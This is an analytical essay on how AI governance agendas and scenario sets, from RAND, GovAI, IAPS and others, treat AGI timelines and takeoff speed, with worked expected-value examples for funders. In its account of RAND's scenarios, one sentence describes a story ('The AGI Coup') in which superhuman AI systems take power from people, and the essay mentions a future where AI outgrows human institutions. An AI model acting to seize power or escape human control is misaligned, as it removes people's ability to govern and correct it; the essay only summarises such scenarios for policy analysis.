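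A missing date can be deliberate, especially in work that tries to bring opposing camps together, such as *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026). *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, also examines competition with China without judging whether or when AGI will emerge. But the RAND scenarios also leave takeoff speed unclear, and their outcomes depend on it. In "The New '90s", other countries build AGI more than a year after the United States. A year's lead could decide who runs the world if AI improves beyond recognition within months, but it might be worth about as much as a year's lead in mobile phones if the effects take twenty years to spread.

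Pavel and colleagues say it isn't clear whether being first brings a lasting advantage. They don't tie the answer to takeoff speed, though, which seems to vary from story to story. In "The AGI Coup", AI speeds up AI research until the systems are clearly superhuman, and they then take power from people. Other stories don't mention AI speeding up its own development. A reader comparing the outcomes could easily attribute an effect to centralisation when it comes partly from takeoff speed.

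The researchers' script for 26 expert interviews included questions about whether humanity was on course to create AGI or unlikely to do so in the near term, and about which of several scenarios was most likely. The published summary of the interviews describes common themes, such as the importance of China, but doesn't report how many experts gave each answer. Those counts would have been only a rough guide to the scenarios' odds, since the experts saw an earlier set of scenarios and most of them specialised in AI. But readers could have used them to see whether the advice came from people who expected AGI soon.

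### Scenarios about speed

The Centre for Future Generations lets readers choose a takeoff speed. It began with nine yes-or-no questions about the future, which allow 512 combinations of answers. One is whether AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. Others concern open models, the American lead over China and whether anyone knows how to align very capable AI. The Centre discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into a manageable number of scenarios.

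In Plateau, companies run out of good training data, agents lose track of long tasks and investors stop paying for ever-larger models. In Big AI, agents transform office work but still need supervision. They speed up AI research by about 50% compared with 2024 but cannot do original science. Diplomacy belongs to the faster group, along with Arms Race and Take-off. It assumes that AI systems help to train their own successors and that control methods fall behind. Each scenario opens with a short list of assumptions like these, so a reader who doubts the software feedback loop can find a scenario that fits that view in a minute or two.

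The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios still fix some premises. They start in 2025 and end by 2032, so they leave out the possibility that nothing dramatic happens until 2040 and a fast takeoff follows. The Centre also says there is no business-as-usual scenario, because wide use of existing AI would be enough to change work and culture. That claim is reasonable, but it excludes the view that AI will matter about as much as spreadsheets did.

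The sorting process added other premises that are harder to notice. The Centre treated an arms race without automated AI research as unrealistic, because governments probably wouldn't see AI as a top security priority without the rapid gains from that automation. None of its five scenarios therefore has the United States and China racing to build ordinary military AI. The Centre also considered a "discontinuous take-off", in which a company goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month. It left this out of its nine questions because it thought the main effect would be a higher risk of misalignment. But a take-off that fast would also have a large effect on governance, because no legislature could respond in time.

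| Work | What separates the scenarios | When very capable AI arrives | How fast change follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Scher | How governments respond | Within years to decades in all four | Human-level to superhuman in under ten years in all four |
| Pavel and colleagues | How many actors lead, and who gains power | No date; AGI is possible in all eight | Unstated, and apparently different between stories |
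| Centre for Future Generations | Fast or gradual progress, and one leader or many | All events fall between 2025 and 2032 | Readers can choose fast or gradual |

None of the three lets a reader compare an early arrival with a late one. That would be a serious gap for the inspectorate's funder, who worries mainly about whether the inspectorate will open in time.

Readers can check the Centre's dates, which is an advantage over RAND's undated stories. In Plateau, progress levels off further by late 2026 and money for training larger models dries up. But METR's November report found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, and Alphabet is still spending heavily on infrastructure. A reader who gave Plateau a good chance in 2025 should give it less now, at least on its original schedule.

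The Centre also published figures to help readers compare the scenarios. The computing power behind the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. The Centre measured AI research ability with RE-Bench, a METR test on which a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. Gradual scenarios add roughly 0.05 to 0.1 a year, and fast ones 0.2 to 0.25, with exceptions for major events. At the time, the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus was 1.21 by the end of 2025, the same as the Centre's figure for Take-off. The Centre says it decided against giving its scenarios likelihoods, but the Metaculus comparison, in an appendix, is a clue to what forecasters expected.

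### Policies that wait for a threshold

An if-then proposal makes a policy depend on an event instead of a date. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) responded in August with *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They found the idea of pacing vague and proposed a conditional version. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and at what level. It would act only if companies passed that level, by encouraging them to move staff and computing power into spreading existing AI more widely or into making further automation safer.

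People with very different forecasts could support the same rule without settling who is right. Suppose pacing would cost the economy $100 billion. Someone who sees a 5% chance of crossing the threshold expects the rule to cost $5 billion, and someone who sees an 80% chance expects it to cost $80 billion but also to prevent a likely disaster. Fist and colleagues similarly say that concrete thresholds might let the camps compromise, since some of their dispute over pacing comes from different predictions about how far automation can go.

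Their review of the evidence is consistent with both camps' views. They cite a simple METR model in which AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, and statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that point to full automation by 2028. They also say that full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress. They don't need to choose a year, because the rule would take effect only once the event occurred.

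Assumptions about takeoff speed are harder to avoid. A rule that takes effect at a threshold is useful only if there is still time to act afterwards. If dangerous systems follow within three weeks, the government must already have a plan, the legal power to respond and the staff to detect that the threshold has been crossed. Fist and colleagues warn that acceleration could come quickly and with little warning, and list the time available to policymakers as an open question. They therefore recommend 23 measures to take now, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body.

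These measures need a separate justification because governments would pay for them before anyone crossed the threshold. Fist and colleagues require each measure to cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely. Few agendas concede this much to sceptics. Better biosecurity or a more expert testing body could easily meet the standard. The case is weaker for a data centre built to let outsiders verify what it is doing, since its main use would be to check compliance with limits that a sceptic expects nobody to need.

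The old disagreement could also return when officials choose the threshold. Fist and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI to speed up research and "fully automated" for research that AI runs from start to finish. The threshold would presumably lie somewhere between the two, and they leave its level to later analysis. Someone who fears a fast takeoff will want a low threshold, because a late warning is nearly useless, while a sceptic can accept a very high one. Even if the threshold is precise, people may dispute whether a company has crossed it, as happened with OpenAI's "automated research intern".

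### Models and games that take the premise as an input

A mathematical model can leave the timeline as a variable for the reader to fill in. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) does this for a race between two countries. Each chooses a baseline programme or an accelerated one in which it takes less care over risks. The winner receives *A* and the loser a smaller benefit, *B*. If either country accelerates, both incur a loss *c* to account for dangers such as war or loss of control over AI. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance *x* of winning, where *x* is less than half.

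A country that accelerates against a cautious rival raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Its expected gain, before the cost *c*, is

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

If this is larger than *c*, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race even though both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is larger, neither has a reason to start racing when both are cautious, but they may still race if each expects the other to.

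A second version adds time. In each round there is a probability *p* that AGI doesn't arrive, and the countries then collect some interim return on their investments. This is *C* for each country if both are cautious, and *F* for a country that accelerates alone. If each country picks a strategy and keeps to it, mutual caution is stable when

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

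Suppose each round lasts a year, the term in square brackets is 6 and caution yields 1 more per year than racing does. Mutual caution is then stable only if AGI has less than a one in seven chance of arriving in any given year, which means an average wait of more than seven years. So a reader who expects to wait three years should expect a race, while one who expects to wait fifteen can hope for restraint, even if they agree on everything else.

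Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, but their formula can give the opposite result. Suppose the danger exceeds the prize, so that the bracketed term is −6, but racing earns 1 more per year in the meantime, perhaps because companies sell better products. Caution is then stable only if the average wait is less than seven years, because a longer wait gives a country more time to profit from racing before the danger arrives. A government that wants an agreement therefore can't tell from timelines alone whether a later AGI would help, because the answer also depends on whether caution or racing earns more in the meantime.

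This is a good way to handle disagreement about dates, though Abraham and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They hold *p* constant, so after ten years without AGI the expected wait is as long as it was at the start. They also treat AGI as certain to arrive eventually. They suggest that later work could relax both assumptions. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is another RAND study of the race. It adds cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

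Readers can't adjust the takeoff premise in the same way. Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI, and the game ends when it arrives. In a slow takeoff, the two countries would have years to watch each other and change course after the first human-level systems appeared. A reader who expects a slow takeoff can't make the game represent it by changing *p*.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, in which participants responded to a preset scenario by advising the US president. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a performance threshold it considered to be AGI, and asked the government for help.

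Players given the same premise still disagreed about how much time they had. The 12 months were a target, and players had to judge whether the Chinese programme could meet it and whether the American company's claim was true. Their recommendations depended on how long they thought the government had to respond, which Predd and colleagues report depended on how each player defined AGI. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the usual government procedures. If a scenario author writes "AGI arrives" without saying what it can do, readers may likewise each imagine a different emergency.

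### Can readers supply their own probabilities?

The main objection to scenarios is that nobody can weigh them without probabilities. Research that would be ten times as valuable under a US National Project as under Light-Touch could still be a poor investment if the National Project is very unlikely. RAND's set makes this problem worse because Pavel and colleagues chose futures for their impact, not their probability. Eight scenarios of similar length can look equally likely even if one is a hundred times more likely than another. The climate scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations used as one of its models have the same problem.

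Defenders of scenarios without probabilities can reply that readers should supply their own, and Pavel and colleagues do ask readers to judge how plausible the assumptions are. This has some appeal, because a funder with firm views on AI timelines doesn't need RAND's, and experts on geopolitics may have no special insight into when AGI will arrive. A scenario without probabilities also stays useful when opinions change, as many did this November.

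The reply works for the race model, where a reader can put in any *p* and see the result. It also works fairly well for the Centre's choice between gradual and fast progress, because a threefold speedup of AI research is specific enough to assign a probability to. It works much less well when scenarios overlap. Barnett and Scher expect a mix of their four scenarios and draw paths between them, so Light-Touch could lead to a National Project and then to a Halt. A reader could reasonably give each of those three a 40% chance of happening at some point, for a total of 120%, and would still have to work out how long each stage lasts before deciding what to fund.

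Some scenarios are also choices. A funder deciding whether to support work on a Halt needs to know how much the work would raise the chance of a Halt and how much good a Halt would do. Knowing how likely a Halt is isn't enough, since the purpose of the work is to make one more likely. Timelines matter here, as they do for the inspectorate, because political support for a Halt could take years to build.

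Readers also need some basis for their estimates. The Centre spent about eight months on its scenarios with help from 20 experts, while an official might have an afternoon to read them. An official with no view about automated AI research will probably guess when asked for one, or give every scenario equal odds. The Centre could offer its experts' estimates as a starting point and let readers change them.

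The reply fails if the reader's view isn't among the scenarios. Someone who gives a 60% chance to very capable AI arriving after 2045 can't assign that 60% to any of the Centre's five scenarios, which all end by 2032. Beliefs about likelihood also shaped the choice of scenarios. The Centre discarded combinations it found implausible. Barnett and Scher say they would not have focused on a scenario they thought very unlikely, and that they concentrate on the Halt partly because of how likely they think the different scenarios are. Both the Centre and Barnett and Scher have therefore done some weighing without publishing the weights, so a reader with different odds can't redo it.

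They could fix much of this without forecasting anything by adding a fifth scenario, in which AI capable of catastrophe doesn't arrive for another twenty years. This would need only one more column in their table, showing which of the most important questions would still be worth answering now.

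## Leaving the date out: GovAI, IAPS and RAND's common-ground papers

Barnett and Scher say they expect AI capable of catastrophe to arrive within years to decades. Other groups propose offices, laws and security measures for advanced AI without saying when they expect it to arrive or how fast they expect it to develop.

There is a good case for leaving the date out, because people who disagree about timelines can then support the same proposal. For example, a government committee might be deciding whether to fund an office that tests new AI models before release. One member expects AGI in 2028 and fears a catastrophe. Another expects it in 2045 and wants the office to have years of practice by then. A third thinks AGI is a marketing term but worries about AI helping fraudsters today. All three can vote for the office. If the proposal opened with the claim that AGI will probably arrive by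 2029, the second and third members would disagree with its first sentence, even though they support the office.

### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Legal scholars call this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, took the idea from constitutional law and applied it to AI policy. They think it suits cases where the underlying disagreement is hard to resolve and a shared practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments adopted despite disagreeing about where human rights come from.

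Stix and Maas wrote about a divide between researchers who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who study long-term dangers. Both groups might support limits on military AI. Both might also want scientists to think harder before publishing work that others could misuse, though one group would be thinking of criminals and disinformation and the other of the open development of very advanced AI.

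They argue that experts have more influence when they act together. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals, won over officials at home and abroad, and prepared the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003, which left outsiders with a caricature of their field. Three selected cases are weak evidence that unity made the difference, but officials plausibly discount experts who contradict each other in public.

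Disagreement about timelines meets Stix and Maas's two conditions, since Toner and colleagues doubted that new data would settle the argument about takeoff in advance, and governments are writing AI laws now. It isn't quite the divide that Stix and Maas had in mind, because people who expect AGI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2045 may both belong to the long-term camp.

The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported such agreement at a meeting between policymakers, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, and experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere. The participants broadly agreed that AI could threaten the economy, national security and global stability, although they considered timelines uncertain and the concept of AGI contested. They linked the risks to abilities that AI systems acquire as they develop, so nobody had to predict the year of a single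 milestone.

Stix and Maas also argue that a policy lasts longer if it doesn't assume further advances in AI and still makes sense when they come. An agenda built around the median date for AGI that Kokotajlo gave in January 2025 would have needed a correction within a month and another by August, and leaving out the date would have avoided both.

Stix and Maas explain that these agreements can also fail because the parties never say what their support depends on, so nobody knows in advance when it will collapse. Suppose the committee approves its testing office without agreeing on when the office has to be good at its job. A year later, the office has to choose between hiring contractors at once and paying for doctorates that finish in 2031. The member who expects AGI in 2028 wants the contractors, and the one who expects it in 2045 wants the doctorates.

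An agreement can also be too vague to guide anyone. Stix and Maas contrast the principle that developers should act responsibly, which almost everyone already accepts, with a certification scheme that names specific safety tests and that a government could put into law. And a group that settles early on one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led everyone to prefer another. If the committee members had compared dates, they might have found that a whistleblower law served all of them better.

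Stix and Maas acknowledge that their proposal to set disagreements aside assumes AI policy is urgent, which others might dispute. The proposal therefore itself relies on an assumption about timing.

### Stated reasons and mere practice

People can cooperate while being open about their disagreements, and Stix and Maas don't tell authors to leave forecasts out. RAND's researchers come closer to defending the omission. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd call timelines uncertain but accept AGI as a technically credible possibility. They argue that assuming otherwise would risk leaving the United States "intellectually bankrupt" if AGI arrives. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* also offers common analytic ground to people who disagree about timelines, capabilities and risks. In December 2025, CNAS argued that uncertainty about AGI doesn't excuse policymakers from taking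 precautions against the worst outcomes "before it is too late".

These arguments justify some preparation but offer little guidance on how much. A small planning team makes sense even if a "credible possibility" means a 2% chance, while emergency powers over data centres would need a much higher probability. Acting in time also requires a rough idea of when it will be too late.

Almost any research organisation would have two practical reasons to leave out a date for AGI. Colleagues can write a good paper together without sharing a forecast, and a single official date would misstate the views of many of them. Leaving out the date also lets officials use the paper without having to defend a forecast. A minister who cites a study of chip security may not want to tell parliament that AGI is two years away.

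An organisation that publishes no date doesn't necessarily endorse any of these reasons. Its staff may disagree, or the question may never have come up. Readers can judge how useful the omission is, but they can't tell from the text why the date was left out.

### Do timelines get too much attention?

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue more broadly that strong proposals shouldn't change with every new forecast, and that those that do are probably too fragile to be worth the effort. They think it has been clear for at least two years that the risk is too high and too close, so people should be working on solutions.

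They also think following forecasts closely leads people to make bad decisions. People abandon projects that would have had their greatest effect in 2029, then spend months looking for something faster that is usually worse. The mistake is treating the median forecast as a deadline. A project that peaks in 2029 may still do some good in 2027 and 2028, and if the median is the end of 2028, there is an even chance that the project reaches 2029, its best year.

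Critics agree that people plan too much around the median, but they would plan around a distribution over years instead. They also say that narrowing this distribution would change decisions. If the current American administration will make the most important choices, campaigners need a different political strategy. If those choices come much later, the people who make them may have forgotten anything said in 2025, which favours research and training over publicity. Students need to know whether they have time for a doctorate, and philanthropists need to know whether to spend now.

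The two sides also disagree about whether forecasts help persuade people. The campaigners say that forecasts frighten newcomers and lead to quibbles over details. The critics say that forecasts got governments to take AGI seriously, and think that a specific forecast can help people who have a vague sense that disaster is inevitable. They add that some timeline models give later dates than the gossip around AI companies.

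For most research groups the critics have the better argument, because a group with a dozen possible projects can't decide which to do first without some view of how long it has. A campaign for an indefinite pause is unusual because it can ask for the same thing every year. Its case gets stronger with news that AI is coming sooner, but it is harder to defend if the danger is thirty years away, since a pause that starts now could then mean losing decades of medical and economic benefits.

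The campaigners have a point about robustness. If a proposal is worth adopting under any plausible forecast, its author can say so in a sentence and explain why, which would be more useful to a sceptical funder than leaving the subject out.

### GovAI from 2018 to 2026

GovAI began at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Dafoe wrote its early research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018), and gave timeline estimates near the start. He reported that AI experts saw about a 10% chance within ten years, and about a 25% chance within twenty, of AI that could transform welfare, wealth or power as much as nuclear weapons or even the industrial revolution did. He warned in a footnote that these odds weren't especially reliable, because the experts had no known record of giving accurate probabilities and weren't specialists in forecasting. He added that, in his informal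 judgment, more careful approaches gave a similar timeline.

The footnote also shows that the odds are for a different event: AI that is better than all humans at all tasks. That is a much higher bar than AI that could transform wealth or power. An AI system could transform military power long before it could write better novels than any human, so the odds probably understate the chance of the event in Dafoe's main text. Readers can notice this only because he disclosed the source of the odds. The first of his two periods ends in August 2028.

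Dafoe left takeoff speed open, but he was clearer about what depended on it than most authors who publish their own forecasts. He put it first among his research questions because so much else depended on it. Progress might be sudden if a single ability, such as general reasoning, unlocked many others, if researchers found a better algorithm when enough chips to exploit it were already running, or if AI began to improve AI research. Most transformative abilities would then arrive at about the same time. Much of his proposed work on the kinds of AI and the order of their arrival would be "unproductive", so a funder who expects a fast takeoff knows to skip it.

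He also used a scenario, asking readers to imagine that, a year from then, a leading laboratory realises a big push would probably give it superhuman abilities in strategic areas within 6 to 24 months. These areas might include cyber operations, persuasion and AI research. He called the scenario "urgent, though not implausible" and gave it no probability.

In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), executive director Ben Garfinkel recalls that the organisation started from the then-speculative premise that AI would probably transform the world in the coming decades. He writes that this transformation has begun, and that the key question is what decision-makers can do to shape it. GovAI describes its mission as helping them through the transition to a world with advanced AI. Neither the 2026 research plans nor Garfinkel's note gives a date for that world or a takeoff speed. The plans do add work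 on the impacts of automating AI research and development, alongside work on military uses of AI and on society's resilience to harm.

Garfinkel lists three signs of the transformation: people without technical training now build complex software, many people spend large parts of the day talking to chatbots, and both attackers and defenders use AI in cyberspace. Someone who expects AI to stop improving next year could accept all three. Dafoe's 2018 threshold for transformation was radical change in welfare, wealth or power, and it's hard to tell whether Garfinkel means the same thing. A statement about the present is easier to agree with than a forecast, but a funder learns less from it about what GovAI is preparing for.

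The comparison is imperfect, because Dafoe was introducing a field to new researchers and Garfinkel was reporting on a year's work. GovAI's researchers also still make forecasts. In 2025 they forecast how many models would exceed various thresholds of training compute through 2028. They also asked experts about AI and biological risk, and found that models had already passed capability thresholds that the experts hadn't expected until after 2030. The researchers found this error only because they had asked the experts for dates, though an opponent of dates could cite it as a reason not to build policy on them.

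In one GovAI study, Luca Righetti used a condition instead of a date. He considered what would happen if AI let an extra 10 percentage points of science and engineering graduates make viruses as complex as influenza and also helped them plan attacks. He estimated that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%, which would mean about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. He and his reviewers acknowledged that the uncertainty is large, but a reader who gives the condition a 20% chance of holding in some future year can multiply to get 2,400 additional expected deaths for that year. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues also linked risk to capability in *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, their earlier advice to the White House's science office, but they said only that more extreme risks might emerge as models became more capable,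 which is too vague for a reader to assign a probability.

### IAPS and the five questions

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a think tank that advises officials and companies. On its home page, *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, it says it covers everything from today's most advanced models to potential AGI and superintelligence. The page gives no dates for either.

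IAPS introduces its memo *Priorities for Frontier AI Policy* on the same page by saying that the capabilities of advanced models are improving rapidly and that this raises the stakes. The introduction clearly answers only one of the five questions, by showing that the view is IAPS's own. It names no future event or year. "Rapidly" could describe abilities that double every four months or every two years, and the reader can't tell which policies would be worth having if progress slowed. Readers wouldn't expect a forecast in so short an introduction, so its absence is no evidence about the memo's reasoning.

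IAPS's *Differential Automation* describes a strategy for directing an effective share of the research done with frontier models towards security-critical work. The strategy concerns the automation of research, which AI companies have already begun, so it doesn't need a start date.

The case for giving security a larger share of research depends only partly on speed. Suppose AI makes all research ten times as productive and 5% of the effort goes to security. Security research would then equal half of all the research done before, but other research would also have grown tenfold and would still exceed it by 19 to 1. Doubling security's share to 10% would cut that ratio to 9 to 1, whatever the speed. Speed does change how long anyone has to shift the share. If research is automated over ten years, a government could use grants and contracts to shift it. If automation takes three months, security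 will probably get whatever share the companies had already chosen.

Other IAPS proposals respond to things that have already happened. Digital Watch's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks* describes IAPS's call for a national security strategy for frontier AI, made after reports about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. IAPS wanted stronger protection for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), closer monitoring of adversaries' AI development, and better information-sharing between agencies and companies. People who doubt that AGI is coming can support these measures because the model already exists.

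IAPS's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* also uses a condition in place of a date. The paper asks who should know first "if and when" someone discovers that an AI system can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. This doesn't require predicting the year of the discovery but, as with the thresholds that Fist and colleagues propose, a warning helps only if officials have time to act on it.

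### RAND's plans for any course of events

RAND's researchers have tried to write strategies that don't depend on a forecast. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd and colleagues argue that before humanity can benefit from AI, it needs a way to coexist with AI while people keep meaningful control over their lives. They say it also needs a global security architecture that keeps rivals stable enough for anyone to build that coexistence. According to a summary from Fudan University, they think that even the United States and China share an interest in avoiding futures that would end their capacity for self-determination.

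People who want AI sooner and people who fear it can both accept these aims, but agreement gets harder once someone asks how long the stability has to last. If the institutions for coexistence take ten years to build and AI goes from human-level to vastly superhuman in one year, stability between countries won't be enough. Someone would also have to slow AI down, which is what the two camps disagree about. If the change takes thirty years, the plan could work without a slowdown.

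Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, are more explicit about robustness. They want the United States to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI "regardless of the course it takes". They think an all-out race is dangerous, and that countries race because they expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Inspired by the Cold War developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, they propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace.

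In RAND's prisoner's dilemma model, resilience could remove a country's incentive to race by making it less bad to come second. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70% but adds danger that subtracts 10. Accelerating then adds 20 in expected value, which outweighs the danger, so the country races. If resilience makes coming second worth 60, accelerating adds only 8, and the country does better not to accelerate.

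This works fully only if both countries become resilient. If China accelerates anyway, the United States faces the danger whatever it does, and it can still gain 8 by accelerating too. But it now loses much less if it doesn't.

The strategy may well work for any arrival date, since resilience is useful in 2028 and in 2045, but it is less clear that it works for any takeoff speed. American defences have to keep pace with weapons that a rival's AI keeps improving, which they might do if each generation of weapons takes two years. If a rival gains decades of military technology in a few months, coming second may be worth almost nothing, however much the United States has spent on resilience.

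A broad term can hide the same problem. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), another RAND paper, uses "advanced AI" for existing systems as well as for AGI and superintelligence. That breadth suits a general argument for resilience and risk management. But a funder told that a measure will help a country cope with advanced AI needs to know whether that means a better chatbot or something far more capable than any human.

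At least one RAND paper relies on a timeline, though a vague one. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, 2025) asks for an expert report to European leaders within about six months because "AGI may be near".

### Recovering the premises of one paper

When authors don't state their premises, a reader can try to infer them from the AI capabilities the authors describe, the people and institutions they expect to act, and the time their proposals need. This shows what has to be true for the work to be valuable, but not what the authors believe.

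*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, January 2025) is a good test because GovAI highlights it in the annual report and the paper's abstract contains no date. AI agents are systems that plan and carry out tasks such as making phone calls or buying goods. Chan, Wei and colleagues propose shared technical systems outside the agents, similar to HTTPS, the protocol any website can use to secure its traffic. The systems would link actions to particular agents and their users, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and remedy harm. For example, a protocol could tie each agent to a person by building on OpenID, which lets people use one account to log in to many sites.

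The proposal assumes modest capabilities. The agents described in the abstract already existed in early 2025, and the authors expect them to take on more tasks. The proposal depends on agents being common but not on AGI, so someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away can still want to know whose agent made a purchase.

The paper's assumptions are easier to infer from the actors its abstract mentions, which include legal and economic systems, digital service providers and the people whom agents deal with. One of its examples is a user who tells an agent to do something illegal. According to the paper, even a well-aligned agent gives the other party no assurance that some human will be held accountable. This part of the proposal depends on courts still being able to punish the person behind the agent and companies still being able to cut an agent off. It would be much less useful if AI systems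 could easily defeat the people who run the infrastructure.

The abstract doesn't say how long the work would take, so the reader has to estimate. HTTPS appeared in the mid-1990s and didn't carry most web browsing until about 2017. Agent protocols could spread much faster, because a few large companies build most of the popular agents and OpenID already exists. Two to ten years is a reasonable guess, which puts widespread use between 2027 and 2035.

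Cotra gives three views of what follows her 2028 milestone, and the guess about which is right matters a lot. The table assumes that human institutions lose control by the end of 2028 on the fast view and by 2033 on the slow one.

| View of takeoff | Useful life if adopted in 2027 | Useful life if adopted in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, within months | Up to two years | None |
| Slow, within years | About six years | None |
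| No takeoff | Decades | Decades |

The unstated premise is therefore that AI agents will become common well before AI outgrows the control of human institutions, leaving enough time to adopt the infrastructure. A funder who expects a fast takeoff in 2028 should support the proposal only if adoption can be very quick, but one who expects no takeoff needn't worry about how long it takes.

### How far to trust such a reading

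The abstract directly supports the premise about agents becoming common. The premise about courts and companies is much less certain. It is an inference from the paper's examples, and another reader could reasonably reject it. Tools that detect harmful actions might also help people catch dangerous AI early, which could make the infrastructure most valuable under the fast view. The adoption time is a guess based on the history of the web, and most of the table depends on it.

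The method also gives mixed results when authors have said something about timing. A reader who knew only that Negele wanted a report in six months would infer that AGI might come soon, and Negele does say this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes national regulation and international bodies modelled on nuclear inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and says that building these institutions may take years or decades. A reader might infer that Belfield expects AI to develop slowly, but someone who expects AGI soon could also say, as Belfield does, that progress is incremental and governments have already taken the first steps, if they thought a partly built system was valuable.

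Published work may also be a poor sample of what an organisation thinks. IAPS says in *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* that it does both public and non-public work, so its publications may not include everything it tells officials. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* has eight authors, whose timelines may differ. GovAI also plans to expand into the impacts of automated AI research, and someone who expects a fast takeoff could sensibly support both kinds of work as a hedge.

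A funder who has to rely on this method should ask two people to read the paper separately and compare their answers. If one concludes that a project needs three more years of ordinary politics and the other says fifteen, the text doesn't settle the question and the funder should ask the authors. Chan, Wei and colleagues could answer without giving a date for AGI, since they would only have to say how long adoption is likely to take and whether the infrastructure would still work if AI became much more capable than the people running it.

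## Does the premise change which work is worth funding?

A funder doesn't need to work out an agenda's unstated premise if the same projects would rank highest under any plausible view of timelines and takeoff. Readers would then lose very little when an agenda leaves out the date. Some people in the field do think that the right actions are mostly the same whatever the timeline. Whether they are right depends on how much each project's value changes from one scenario to another.

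### Two projects and a break-even probability

The expected value of a project is the sum, over all scenarios, of the probability of each scenario times the project's conditional value in it. With probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and conditional values *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, that is

*p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ.

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects that cost the same. Project A is the inspectorate, which takes six years to build. In arbitrary units, it is worth 1 if transformative AI comes before 2032, because no inspector will have started work, and 10 if it comes later. Project B is an emergency protocol, a short plan for what governments do in the first weeks of an AI crisis. It is worth 6 if transformative AI comes before 2032, because little else will be ready, and 3 if it comes later, because officials will have had time to write better plans.

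If *p* is the probability that transformative AI comes before 2032, the inspectorate is worth 10 − 9*p* and the protocol 3 + 3*p*. They are worth the same at the break-even probability of 7/12, or about 0.58. An author who puts *p* at 0.7 should prefer the protocol, by 5.1 to 3.7. A reader who puts it at 0.3 should prefer the inspectorate, by 7.3 to 3.9, even if the two agree completely about what each project would achieve. By the reader's own estimate, following the author's advice would yield little more than half the value of funding the inspectorate.

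Many disagreements about dates do little or no harm. People who put *p* at 0.65 and 0.9 both choose the protocol. Someone at 0.55 who takes the advice of someone at 0.65 makes only a small mistake, because the protocol is worth 4.65 to them and the inspectorate 5.05. If one project is better in both scenarios, no forecast can change the choice. For example, if the inspectorate were worth 7 before 2032, perhaps because the treaty talks alone would calm an arms race, it would be the better choice at every value of *p*. RAND's Frelinger and Mueller hope that their rideout strategy is better in both scenarios.

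### Why a probability isn't enough

To re-rank the projects, a reader who disagrees with an agenda's probability needs the conditional values as well. An agenda might give a 70% chance of transformative AI before 2032 and recommend the protocol without stating those values. With the values above, a reader who puts the chance at 30% should fund the inspectorate instead. But if the inspectorate were worth only 4 after 2032, the break-even probability would fall to one in six, and the same reader should stay with the protocol, whose expected value would be 3.9 against the inspectorate's 3.1. The agenda would look the same in both cases, so the reader couldn't tell from it which project to fund.

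An agenda that chooses between two projects can state in one sentence how that choice depends on timelines: "We would fund the inspectorate instead if we thought the chance of transformative AI before 2032 was below 58%." A reader can act on this without knowing the author's own probability.

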